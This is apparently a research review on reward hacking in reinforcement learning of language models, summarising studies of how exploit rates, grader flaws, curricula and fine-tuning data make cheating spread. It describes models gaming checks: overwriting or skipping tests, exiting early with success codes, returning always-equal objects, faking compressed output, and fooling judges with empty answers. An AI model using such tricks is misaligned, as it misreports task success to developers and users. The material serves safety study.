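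The calculations so far hold the exploit's rate fixed until its first hit. If other changes in the model instead raise the rate from one in a million to one in 100,000 after 100 steps and one in 10,000 after 200, the run would average 2.8 hits, and the chance of at least one would rise from 7% to 94%. Almost all of the expected hits come from the last 100 steps. If the rate fell tenfold at the same two points, the chance would be about 3%. Measuring the rate before training can't distinguish these cases, because it starts at one in a million in all of them.

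Partial rewards can raise the rate at which a model samples an exploit. The random eight-letter password in the previous section is nearly impossible to guess if the check only accepts or rejects it as a whole. If the check confirms each correct letter in turn, 208 guesses are enough, because each of the eight letters has only 26 options. A coding grader that gives partial reward for each test passed can make an exploit easier to find in the same way. A model that special-cases one test gets a small reward and may then extend the trick to the others. GRPO gives a lone partial success as much credit as a lone complete success, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. A reward of 0.1 among seven zeros has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a reward of 1 among seven zeros.

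Training on easier prompts can also help a model learn to solve harder ones. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems* trains a model on hard problems together with versions that include the opening of a known solution. The opening lets the model earn some rewards, and what it learns carries over to the original prompts, where it solves more problems than after standard training. An exploit could spread the same way if a few prompts included part of the grading code. The model would learn the exploit on prompts that showed the flaw and might then use it on prompts where the code was hidden.

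### What coverage theory proves

The general theory behind these calculations concerns coverage, or how much probability a base model gives to good responses. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the largest factor by which the optimal KL-regularised model raises any response's probability above the reference model's. This is roughly the number of samples needed from the reference model to see a high reward by chance. For the one-in-a-trillion exploit with λ = 0.04, the coefficient is about 67 billion.

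Foster and colleagues study models in which the score of a response is a weighted sum of d features, much like a network with all but its last layer frozen. The algorithm can learn about responses only by sampling them, though it may sample from updated models as well as the reference. They prove that, in the worst case, it must either check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

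min{e^(λ²d/2), e^(1/(2λ)), C},

where C is the allowed coverage coefficient. With λ = 0.04 and enough features, the middle term is the smallest, at about 270,000. The guaranteed cost is therefore far below 67 billion, although actual training may need many more samples than the bound. The proof also relies on a single hidden response that the algorithm has no efficient way to locate. An exploit whose parts are useful elsewhere may be much easier to find.

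The theorem applies to the amount of sampling, not the number of reward checks. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many responses but checks only those whose features differ enough from earlier ones, so poor coverage doesn't increase the number of checks. They also show that exploring token by token can exponentially reduce the amount of sampling needed. If a model must double the probability of each token in a 40-token response, the probability of the whole response must rise by a factor of about a trillion. The exponential reduction requires the optimal model to have the same simple form at every token, which isn't true in general.

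Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a method closer to ordinary training. They again use a model with fixed features and assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, which some setting of the weights favours at every token by a margin γ. If the model that generates the samples gives that response a probability of at least α, training can reduce the error to ε with roughly (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks. When the correct response is rare, the number of checks therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. The guarantee requires the sampling probability to stay at or above α throughout training, but in a real run it can fall as other behaviours become more likely.

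Outside the base model's effective support, the worst-case number of attempts grows with k^N, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is now the length of the response. Rewarding each correct token reduces this to about N × k, as with the password. In simulations, responses that started with almost no probability stayed that unlikely when only the final answer was rewarded, but became more likely when each token was rewarded. Assuming a single correct response overstates how hard exploits are to find, since they usually work in many wordings.

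In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine how pretraining produces coverage. They define a model's coverage profile as the share of a target distribution's responses that the model produces at least N times less often than the target does, so a smaller share means better coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best, to succeed. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". They also prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even when its average prediction error over whole responses is large, if the model class can represent the training data's distribution.

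The theory's simplest example is a model that learns the frequency of a yes-or-no event by counting. If one training text in a million shows an exploit, the model has a 97% chance of learning at least half the true frequency from ten million texts. From 100,000 texts, it would probably learn a frequency of zero. Pretraining data can therefore give a model a small but usable starting rate for an exploit that appears in very few documents. But researchers usually can't calculate that rate from the theory, because the coverage profile depends on the unknown probabilities of the training data.

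## Which exploits training finds when the starting rate is known

Researchers who know which exploit to look for can measure its starting rate by sampling the model before training, then train the model and see whether the exploit spreads. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with language-model judges that grade mathematics answers. A judge compares a model's answer with the correct one and gives a reward if it classifies them as equivalent. Some judges also accept a lone "{", or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

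Lyu and colleagues sorted these empty answers into 14 families, including gibberish, fake system notices and bare claims that the answer is correct. Their rules assigned a rollout to a family only if the rollout contained no boxed answer and no real mathematical work. The rules flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions, so they are unlikely to mistake one for an exploit.

### Exposure

An exploit earns a reward only if the model samples it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define an exploit's exposure as the number of rollouts per training step, multiplied by the share that contain the exploit and by the judge's acceptance rate for it. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3, so training would start with about three rewarded exploits per step.

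The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote only 19 of these empty answers in 174,760 rollouts. To raise the rates, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each family of exploits made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The percentages rotated across three versions of the model, so a family's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges. After measuring the new rates, the researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps with a judge's verdict as the only reward.

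An exploit counted as spreading when the share of test answers that used it successfully rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 33 main runs with seeded models. In all 12, the family with the highest exposure spread first. The family with the highest judge acceptance rate spread first in 6 of them, and the family the model sampled most often spread first in 2.

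A harder test used only two families per model, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one family while either the acceptance rate or the sampling rate predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

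| Pair | Exploit | Share of rollouts before training | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Step at which it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim to have used advanced algorithms | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| 1 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | – |
| 2 | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| 3 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
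| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | – |

In the second pair, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by the end of training. Once most responses in a group use "{", the group's average reward approaches 69%, so "{" gains little more. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, still beats that average. Exposure before training therefore predicts which exploit spreads first, but a rarer, more reliable one can overtake it.

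### How many rewards an exploit needs

These runs allow a rough estimate of how much each reward raises an exploit's rate, which the calculations in the previous section depended on. Each family that spread in the main runs earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it did so. These families earned those rewards at an average of 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. If every reward raised the rate by the same percentage, that percentage was at most about 1%. At 1% per reward, an exploit takes about 100 times as long to become common as to earn its first reward.

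Two check runs are consistent with this. In one, Lyu and colleagues trained the unseeded model against a judge with known flaws. The model wrote 5 of the empty answers in 76,800 rollouts, and none of the families spread. In the other, they built a judge that accepted every answer outside a box. Exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, or one in 128 rollouts. The checks differ in both the judge and the flaw, so they can't isolate the effect of the number of rewards. But the main runs give a similar figure. No family with an exposure below 1.92, or one reward in 133 rollouts, spread within 300 steps.

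The discovery formula gives a run of 76,800 rollouts a better than even chance of sampling an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts. With these training settings, an exploit had to earn rewards at about 750 times that rate to spread before the run ended. Most of the protection against rare exploits came from their slow growth after the first reward.

Growth can be much faster. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest. A hidden part of the reward was for using one specific word, which the prompt never mentioned.

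| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (48% at step 100) |

If each step used 128 stories, every reward raised the rates of the four rarest words by roughly 3% to 6%. The learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference, although the models and rewards also differed.

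Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit but never makes it safe. The evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because even "Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 640. All the published rates are whole multiples of 1/640, so the researchers may have counted 640 stories and seen "Tuesday" once. One appearance in 640 stories is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 25,000 to one in 115.

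### Honest success changes an exploit's value

In the main runs, exploits spread in 12 cases, all on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all rollouts on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

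Exploits also had less room to beat the average reward on easy problems. One judge accepted "{" 63% of the time, far above the average reward on hard problems but close to the average on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this effect, the adjusted measure was slightly better at separating the exploits that spread from those that didn't. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

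Prime Intellect also ran experiments on tasks with explicit writing rules. The rewarded word spread fastest when the stated task was almost impossible, reaching half of the responses in 38 steps, compared with 77 when the model could steadily improve at the task. When the task was so easy that the model got full marks from the start, the word still reached half of the responses in 47 steps, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw no spreading on easy problems.

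The difference probably comes from the rewards. Prime Intellect's hidden word added to the score even when the response was otherwise perfect. If every response gets full marks for the task, only the word makes their scores differ. With a pass-or-fail judge, an exploit can't score higher than a correct answer. Easy prompts may therefore protect a pass-or-fail grader but not one that gives bonus points.

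### The same exploit under different training recipes

Deng and colleagues kept the exploit the same and changed the training recipe. Their Overwrite environment has the run_tests() loophole, and its prompt names the function but doesn't show it. In their Lazy environment, a program earns the full reward if it passes the example tests printed in the prompt, so a model can hard-code the expected outputs.

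Before training, the researchers sampled the Overwrite model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, about a million samples in total. For Lazy, they drew 256 samples on each of 950 problems. They then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and recorded the "onset", the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

A model with a higher starting rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of rollouts per prompt. More rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, as expected if the model finds a rare exploit sooner. But going from 16 to 64 rollouts quadrupled the samples per step, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean the model needed fewer samples.

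The exploit began earlier when easy prompts came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard prompts late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the exploit. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits spread on hard problems.

In the Lazy environment, flawed attempts at a real solution were at first fairly common among programs that passed only the example tests, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. One hard-coded program returned 3, 6 and 580986 for the three example inputs and 0 for everything else. Hard-coding probably became more common because it works reliably on many problems, whereas a flawed algorithm passes the examples only by luck. This explanation would also fit the exposure results, in which "Thought process:" overtook the initially more common "{" because the judge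 accepted it more often.

### Simulating a training run

Because the starting rate didn't predict onset well, Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator of the whole training process. For each prompt, SimHack stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, will hack, or will do neither. To simulate a training step, it draws outcomes from those probabilities for the prompts that the recipe schedules. It scores each outcome relative to the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does, and then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt.

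Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of hacking on a prompt, relative to doing neither. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes Δ by

η × (A × Δ + b),

where η scales with the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the shift so far, and b adds a new one. Both depend on the sampled outcomes and on how strongly each prompt influences the others. The researchers estimate these influences from real runs, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. A similar equation tracks correct solutions.

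SimHack was fitted to 10 runs of the 0.6B model and given the 4B model's starting rates, but no data from the 4B model's training. It predicted the median onset for eight 4B recipes with an average error of 11.3%. Five real runs of a recipe predicted the median onset of five others with an average error of 23.5%, so luck considerably affects when an exploit takes over. SimHack also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset better than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

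One recipe makes SimHack's average error look slightly better than it should. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵, both prediction errors are exactly zero, probably because no run with this recipe reached onset. Deng and colleagues record such runs as reaching onset at the last step. SimHack's average error on the other seven recipes is 12.9%. The zero errors also suggest that cutting the learning rate by more than half kept a known exploit from taking over during the run.

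The researchers then used SimHack to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it. But SimHack needs data from earlier runs in the same environment. If the initial samples contain no hacking on a prompt, it substitutes a small positive probability, so it can't distinguish a rare exploit from one that the model will never find.

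### A few exploits in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* examines how examples of cheating in earlier training affect later reinforcement learning. The model receives a Countdown puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and it returns edited versions of both. It can therefore cheat by changing the puzzle or the checker.

Of eight models trained directly with RLVR, only two learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, always cheated by changing the puzzle. For example, when asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it failed, wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, and changed the target to 175.

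Before RLVR, the researchers also fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of the answers, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still cheated very rarely when RLVR began, but the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. Neither model had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning.

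When the researchers removed the cheating answers before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed near zero throughout RLVR. This is strong evidence that the cheating answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, lead to cheating during RLVR, because the model still learned from thousands of honest answers. If a model cheated at the rate found in its fine-tuning examples, a step of 256 rollouts would contain about three exploits. That is above the exposure of 1.92 that the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' work needed, though the tasks and learning rates differ.

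The examples may also have determined which exploit the model learned. After fine-tuning and RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by overriding the checker, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The 3B model, which had never seen those examples, changed the target instead, but it was also a different model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Larger proportions of cheating examples made exploits appear sooner. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were examples of cheating. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every proportion, so larger proportions only made it reach that rate faster. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the smallest proportion and around 50% with the larger ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained with the original proportion of 1.2%, hardly cheated at all.

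*Countdown-Code* also tested the models on HumanEval, programming problems they had not trained on. Among programs that passed the visible tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after RLVR. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RLVR. These increases show that cheating carried over from the puzzles, but not that training found a new exploit on HumanEval. The 3% figure for Qwen3-8B is uncertain because the language model that labelled the programs agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of the checked cases at that stage.

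### Does a low starting rate delay an exploit or prevent it?

With the recipe fixed, exploits that start out rarer take longer to spread. Lyu and colleagues found that halving an exploit's exposure roughly doubled the number of steps before it spread. The unseeded model's 19 empty answers would give an exposure of about 0.028 if they all belonged to one family and the judge accepted every one. Extending the fitted line to that exposure predicts that the exploit would spread after about 11,000 steps, or 2.9 million rollouts. ProRL v2 probably used more than eight times as many rollouts. But the line comes from exploits at least 70 times as common, and families that the judge seldom accepted tended to die out during training.

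Deng and colleagues' results don't contradict this. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits under one recipe and accounted for how often each was rewarded, whereas Deng and colleagues compared whole recipes by starting rate. Lyu and colleagues also count an exploit as having spread once it gains 5 percentage points, while Deng and colleagues define onset as the point when it appears in half of all rollouts. Together, the studies suggest that a low starting rate delays an exploit by an amount that depends on the recipe, and prevents it only if training stops first.

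Learning to do the intended task can also raise or lower an exploit's rate during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions. In six of eight settings, the model began to exploit the bias between steps 68 and 478. The two latest starts were in settings where, early in training, the rewarded feature was much less common in good answers than in bad ones, so learning to answer well probably worked against the exploit there. The model never exploited the bias in the other two settings. The researchers attribute this to the exploit's rarity, but they didn't run the longer training that would test that explanation.

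### The three positions, and what remains untested

If the reweighting position is right, a wide enough search before training will find the exploits that later spread. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, 4,000 samples from each starting model on each set of problems were enough to find every exploit that prevailed. This is a weak test because the researchers had planted those exploits. Deng and colleagues drew a million samples, about 17 times as many as in their average training run, which is the right scale for a proper test. None of these studies reports an exploit that was absent from a search of that size and later became common.

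Longer runs should find more exploits whether longer training reaches new solutions or only reweights existing ones. Under reweighting, a longer run draws more samples and gives each exploit more time to become more frequent. Both positions therefore fit the finding that three of the six biases Wang, Hao and colleagues' model exploited took hold only after step 300, by which point Lyu and colleagues' runs had ended. Evidence that an exploit's rate rose before its first reward would distinguish the two positions, but none of these experiments shows this.

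Some evidence supports the view that the outcome depends on the model's component skills. Changing the target in a Countdown puzzle takes only an ordinary edit to a file that the model already has to edit. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation of a bias towards a strict output format spread unusually slowly once it had begun. When they asked Qwen3-4B for that format directly, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other biases. But the experiments didn't measure the separate steps of a longer exploit, so they can't show whether training combines such steps into one.

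The researchers trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly from the Qwen family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. After supervised fine-tuning, models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did. Exploits may therefore spread faster in other models than these experiments suggest. The exploits also fit in a single response, unlike those available to an agent that can explore a system over many steps.

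Researchers can measure the rate of an exploit that uses a planted loophole because they already know what to count. In ordinary training, a developer may not recognise the exploit in the initial samples, and even a known exploit may be too rare to measure by standard sampling. EleutherAI's work on reward-hacking indicators examines importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating such low rates. If an exploit is absent from Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples, its exposure could still be as high as 0.19. According to their fitted line, an exploit with that exposure could spread after about 1,600 steps, which is well beyond the end of their runs but only about halfway through ProRL v2's.

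## Exploits found with and without being told of them

In the experiments with planted loopholes, the researchers knew which exploit to expect, so the results don't show whether training also finds exploits that nobody has pointed out or whether the model must first learn of them some other way. If training only reweights behaviors the model already has, an exploit that the starting model almost never tries should stay unused until someone raises its starting rate. The other two positions allow for more discovery, especially when a model can act, see what happens and act again.

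*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), an influential study from Anthropic, examined what else a model learns once it has learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers first told the model about the hacks, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, which are invented texts written to resemble pretraining data. In some versions, they diluted these documents with ordinary pretraining text. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where the hacks worked.

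*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) says that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts that describe them. If this second-hand account is right, Claude's starting rates for those hacks were too low for the training to find and amplify them. The rates were not necessarily zero, and a longer run might have found the hacks anyway. Researchers who want to study the consequences of hacking may give a model such documents so that it hacks, but this hides the natural rate, because any rate they measure afterwards includes the effect of the documents.

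### What the documents changed

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on competition programming problems whose grader had three flaws. A submission could end the test program early with a code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the test report to "passed".

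The researchers removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, so honest work rarely earned a reward. An earlier version had used easier problems. As in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the harder problems made hacking more consistent.

For the seeded runs, the researchers generated about 70,000 documents, including fake news articles, research papers and blog posts, that described the three hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, seeded models mentioned the specific hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for unseeded ones. The documents affected the models' behaviour much less than their knowledge. On coding tasks whose prompts didn't describe the hacks, the seeded models hacked extremely rarely, and the unseeded models never did.

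| What the researchers told the model | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Synthetic documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The prompts in the first row described the hacks but asked the model not to use them. In most of these runs, the model learned to hack anyway, at several strengths of KL penalty. In the third row, a configuration error left the descriptions in the prompts of seeded models.

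The GPT-OSS models were trained on documents describing the hacks, but they didn't learn to use them until the prompt described them too. A model can therefore learn about an exploit without becoming likely to try it, and reinforcement learning can reward only the exploits it tries. Golechha and colleagues also had to help the Olmo models learn to hack after training on the documents, by using larger groups of rollouts and a looser cap on increases in a token's probability. Both changes favour rare successes, but the researchers made them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

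Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way with the hacks disabled, which shows how much of the later misbehaviour comes from hacking. The comparison can't show whether the documents that were enough for Olmo were also necessary, because an unseeded Olmo model might have found the hacks by itself.

Another test gave the 7B Olmo model six versions of the prompt, ranging from asking it to hack to telling it that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, and soonest with those that encouraged hacking. Here too, a lower starting rate seems to have delayed the exploit without preventing it.

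### Models that nobody told

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on coding environments with exploitable rewards, without giving the models any documents or prompts about the hacks. The environments were varied, some adapted from existing benchmarks and some new. They used a curriculum to encourage exploration and did not use a KL penalty. They also changed the mix of environments during training because the models mastered some sooner than others.

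Both models found their first hacks "pretty easily". They overwrote test code or test data, read the expected outputs and returned them, and ended programs early with a success code. They also used objects that count as equal to anything and computed answers before a timer started. In a compression task, one hack saved the original data in a separate file and returned a short string as the "compressed" version. The decompressor then read the data back from the file.

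Two of these hacks were among the three in the UK experiment. The models also learned to change the test framework's settings to skip the tests, which resembles the third. GPT-OSS-120B had failed to learn the UK hacks after reading thousands of documents about them, but here it learned much the same hacks without any documents. Its failure in the UK experiment therefore can't be due to a fixed limit of the model.

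Yudelson and Ivanov varied the tests in a synthetic environment so that no single trick would work on every task. But every test was a command that signalled success in the same way, and both models discovered that they could replace the programs that ran those commands with dummies that always reported success. This surprised the researchers, who had believed that no such exploit existed, so it is better evidence of discovery than finding a planted loophole would be. The hack didn't become dominant, although the researchers think it might have in a longer run.

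Yudelson and Ivanov report no numerical starting rates and no count of rollouts before the first hack, so the study doesn't show how rare any of these hacks was at the start. "Pretty easily" could describe a hack that appeared in one rollout in a hundred or one in 10,000, and either would be common enough to turn up in an ordinary run. They do say that Kimi was less inclined to hack before training. Kimi never found a hack in SWE-Fixer, a software-repair environment where GPT-OSS learned to skip the tests. Reweighting predicts that pattern, but the researchers also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi.

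The two models also started with some knowledge of cheating. Their developers had already post-trained both, so neither was a base model. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data and may already have done so. "Never told" here means only that Yudelson and Ivanov didn't add the knowledge themselves.

Several differences could explain why GPT-OSS-120B hacked in one study and not the other. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments had many more flaws. Their curriculum may have let the model earn rewards from easy hacks before it reached harder ones. Models in their study could also inspect files and try several approaches within a rollout. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

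Instructions against hacking had little lasting effect in the second study either. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that told the model never to hack under any circumstances. The hack rate fell but soon rose again. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the new instruction.

### Move 37

People often cite games as proof that reinforcement learning can find what no human would try. When Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first took its move 37 for a mistake, but the move helped it win. Google DeepMind's account of the project, *AlphaGo*, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Envisioning describes this figure as an estimate, by AlphaGo's policy network, of how likely a human player was to choose the move. The policy network proposes moves and first learned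 from expert human games.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is a poor guide to what training can discover. It applies to one move in one position, which AlphaGo selected with the help of search during the match, and doesn't measure how often a behaviour appeared in training before being rewarded. A behaviour with that rate wouldn't be especially rare for a language model either, since even a fairly small training run would almost certainly sample it. Lee's winning move 78, two games later, had the same rating, so a strong human could find a move this unusual during a game.

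The number of possible moves was also small. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were empty, so trying each one once would take only about 325 simulations. AlphaGo's search begins with the moves that the policy network rates as most probable, but it gives more simulations to any move that leads to good positions. A second network helps evaluate those positions by predicting the winner. The search can therefore select a promising move with a low initial probability within a single turn, before any training update.

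Self-play training let improvements build on one another, which search alone could not do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the project, describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another. AlphaGo Zero, the later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Each improvement changed the games it learned from next, so how often a sequence appears in the first random games is almost useless for predicting how often it appears after weeks of play.

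### The hallucinated Oracle

In one research task based on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, an agent receives a reward only when it reaches the Oracle, a character several levels down. The reward is so rare that agents had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added an intermediate reward. Llama 2, a language model, compared pairs of messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and picked the one that suggested better play. A small network learned to predict these preferences, and its score became that reward.

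With both rewards, the agent completed the task in about 30% of games, or 40% in Dharna and colleagues' later account. But it almost never left the first level. It waited for a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. To a hallucinating player, other monsters keep changing appearance. The agent stayed near one, without attacking, until it happened to look like the Oracle. Because the checker went by appearance, it recorded a success.

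An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this exploit, but the exploit was common when training used the intermediate reward. That reward probably made several of the exploit's steps more frequent. The messages that scored highest included reports of killing monsters and offers to eat a corpse, and the reward also favoured behaviour that kept the agent alive for longer. An agent that already survives, fights and eats is much more likely to find the remaining steps by chance. The component-skills position would predict this difference.

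When Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's instructions without much changing their meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. A developer could not have predicted from the flaw in the checker, or from the agent's behaviour before training, which of the two behaviours it would learn.

A Minecraft project at OpenAI is closer to language-model training because its agents first learned by imitating recordings of human players. Dharna and colleagues recount that a glitch put a crafting table in the agent's inventory that the agent hadn't crafted, and the reward counted it as real. An agent trained with reinforcement learning from the general model found the glitch and got stuck, because it couldn't use the fake table to make anything else. An agent that started from a model of only the first few minutes of play didn't get stuck this way. The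 researchers suspected that it had a stronger habit of crafting things properly. The same reward flaw led to different results after different pretraining, which fits the idea that honest work and exploits compete.

### Which of these advantages language-model agents have

Game agents choose from a small set of actions. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, and a NetHack player has roughly a hundred commands. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion possible two-token continuations. As Yue and colleagues argue, pretraining makes searching this space practical but also keeps the model close to familiar behaviour. An agent trained from random play has no bias towards what people usually do.

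The number of attempts is no longer a clear difference between training game-playing agents and training language models. The standard NetHack agent whose games supplied the data for *Motif* trained for a billion steps, which would be 200,000 games if each lasted 5,000 steps. ProRL v2 may have drawn more than 20 million rollouts. Those were mostly on short tasks, however, and a rollout in which an agent works on a software project for an hour takes far more compute than a mathematics answer. Developers can run fewer of these long rollouts, although each gives the agent more opportunities to find a flaw.

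Search is less complete in language-model training. GRPO draws its rollouts independently, so a trick that one rollout discovers can help the others only after a parameter update. AlphaGo could simulate a move, judge the result and take it back. A coding agent can do something similar in a sandbox by editing a file, running the tests and undoing the edit. If those tests determine its reward, it can check whether an exploit works before submitting. If the reward depends on hidden tests, the agent can't check this directly, but it may still learn a lot from the visible ones.

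Many RLVR tasks reward only the final result, and the NetHack agent found nothing under that condition. But developers increasingly have ways to supply intermediate steps, such as partial credit for tests, language-model judges and curricula that begin with easier tasks. Competition can have a similar effect. In the hide-and-seek games that Dharna and colleagues describe, each team's progress gave the other a new problem just within its reach. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. It took several such rounds for the seekers to discover a physics bug that let them ride on top of boxes.

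### When the environment supplies the missing step

In the pass@k comparisons in mathematics, a model can draw only on the prompt and its parameters. An agent also receives text from its environment, such as error messages and the contents of files. Each new piece of text changes the probabilities of everything the model writes next, without changing its parameters.

Suppose an exploit requires the name of a file that contains the expected answers. A model that must guess the name in a single response might succeed once in a million attempts. In a sandbox, the same model might run the tests in 90% of rollouts, and in half of those, a test fails with an error message that shows the file's location. The model then opens the file 10% of the time, and after reading it, copies the answers 2% of the time. The exploit therefore appears in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 of rollouts, or about one in 1,100.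 With 1,024 samples, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 0.1% with single responses and 60% in the sandbox.

Both figures describe the same model with the same parameters. A single-answer pass@k test can therefore greatly understate what training will reach in an environment, even if training only reweights outputs the model can already produce. Measuring complete rollouts with the tools, files and error messages that training will use avoids this problem. Feedback doesn't always make the exploit more likely, since an error message can also help the model solve the task honestly, which leaves it less to gain from the exploit.

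One of Yudelson and Ivanov's tests after training used a maze task that the model hadn't trained on, with the file that computed the reward somewhere in the file system. The model usually didn't look very hard, but the few times it found the file, it exploited it successfully. The exploit therefore depended on one rare step, the search, which is an ordinary habit that training on honest programming could also reward.

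An agent can also try again after a failure. If each attempt at a trick has a 1% chance of working, 20 independent attempts in one rollout have an 18% chance of at least one success, and failures that reveal something about the grader can improve later attempts. GRPO credits all parts of a rollout equally, so if four tricks fail and the fifth works, it reinforces all five, along with the decision to keep trying.

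In training, Yudelson and Ivanov's models tried one strategy after another until a hack worked. This habit carried over poorly to some new environments, where the models often stopped after the first exploit they tried. A slight penalty on long answers may have contributed. Rewarding hacks in varied environments seems to have taught the models a collection of tricks more reliably than it taught them to keep looking for new ones.

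### The Hugging Face intrusion

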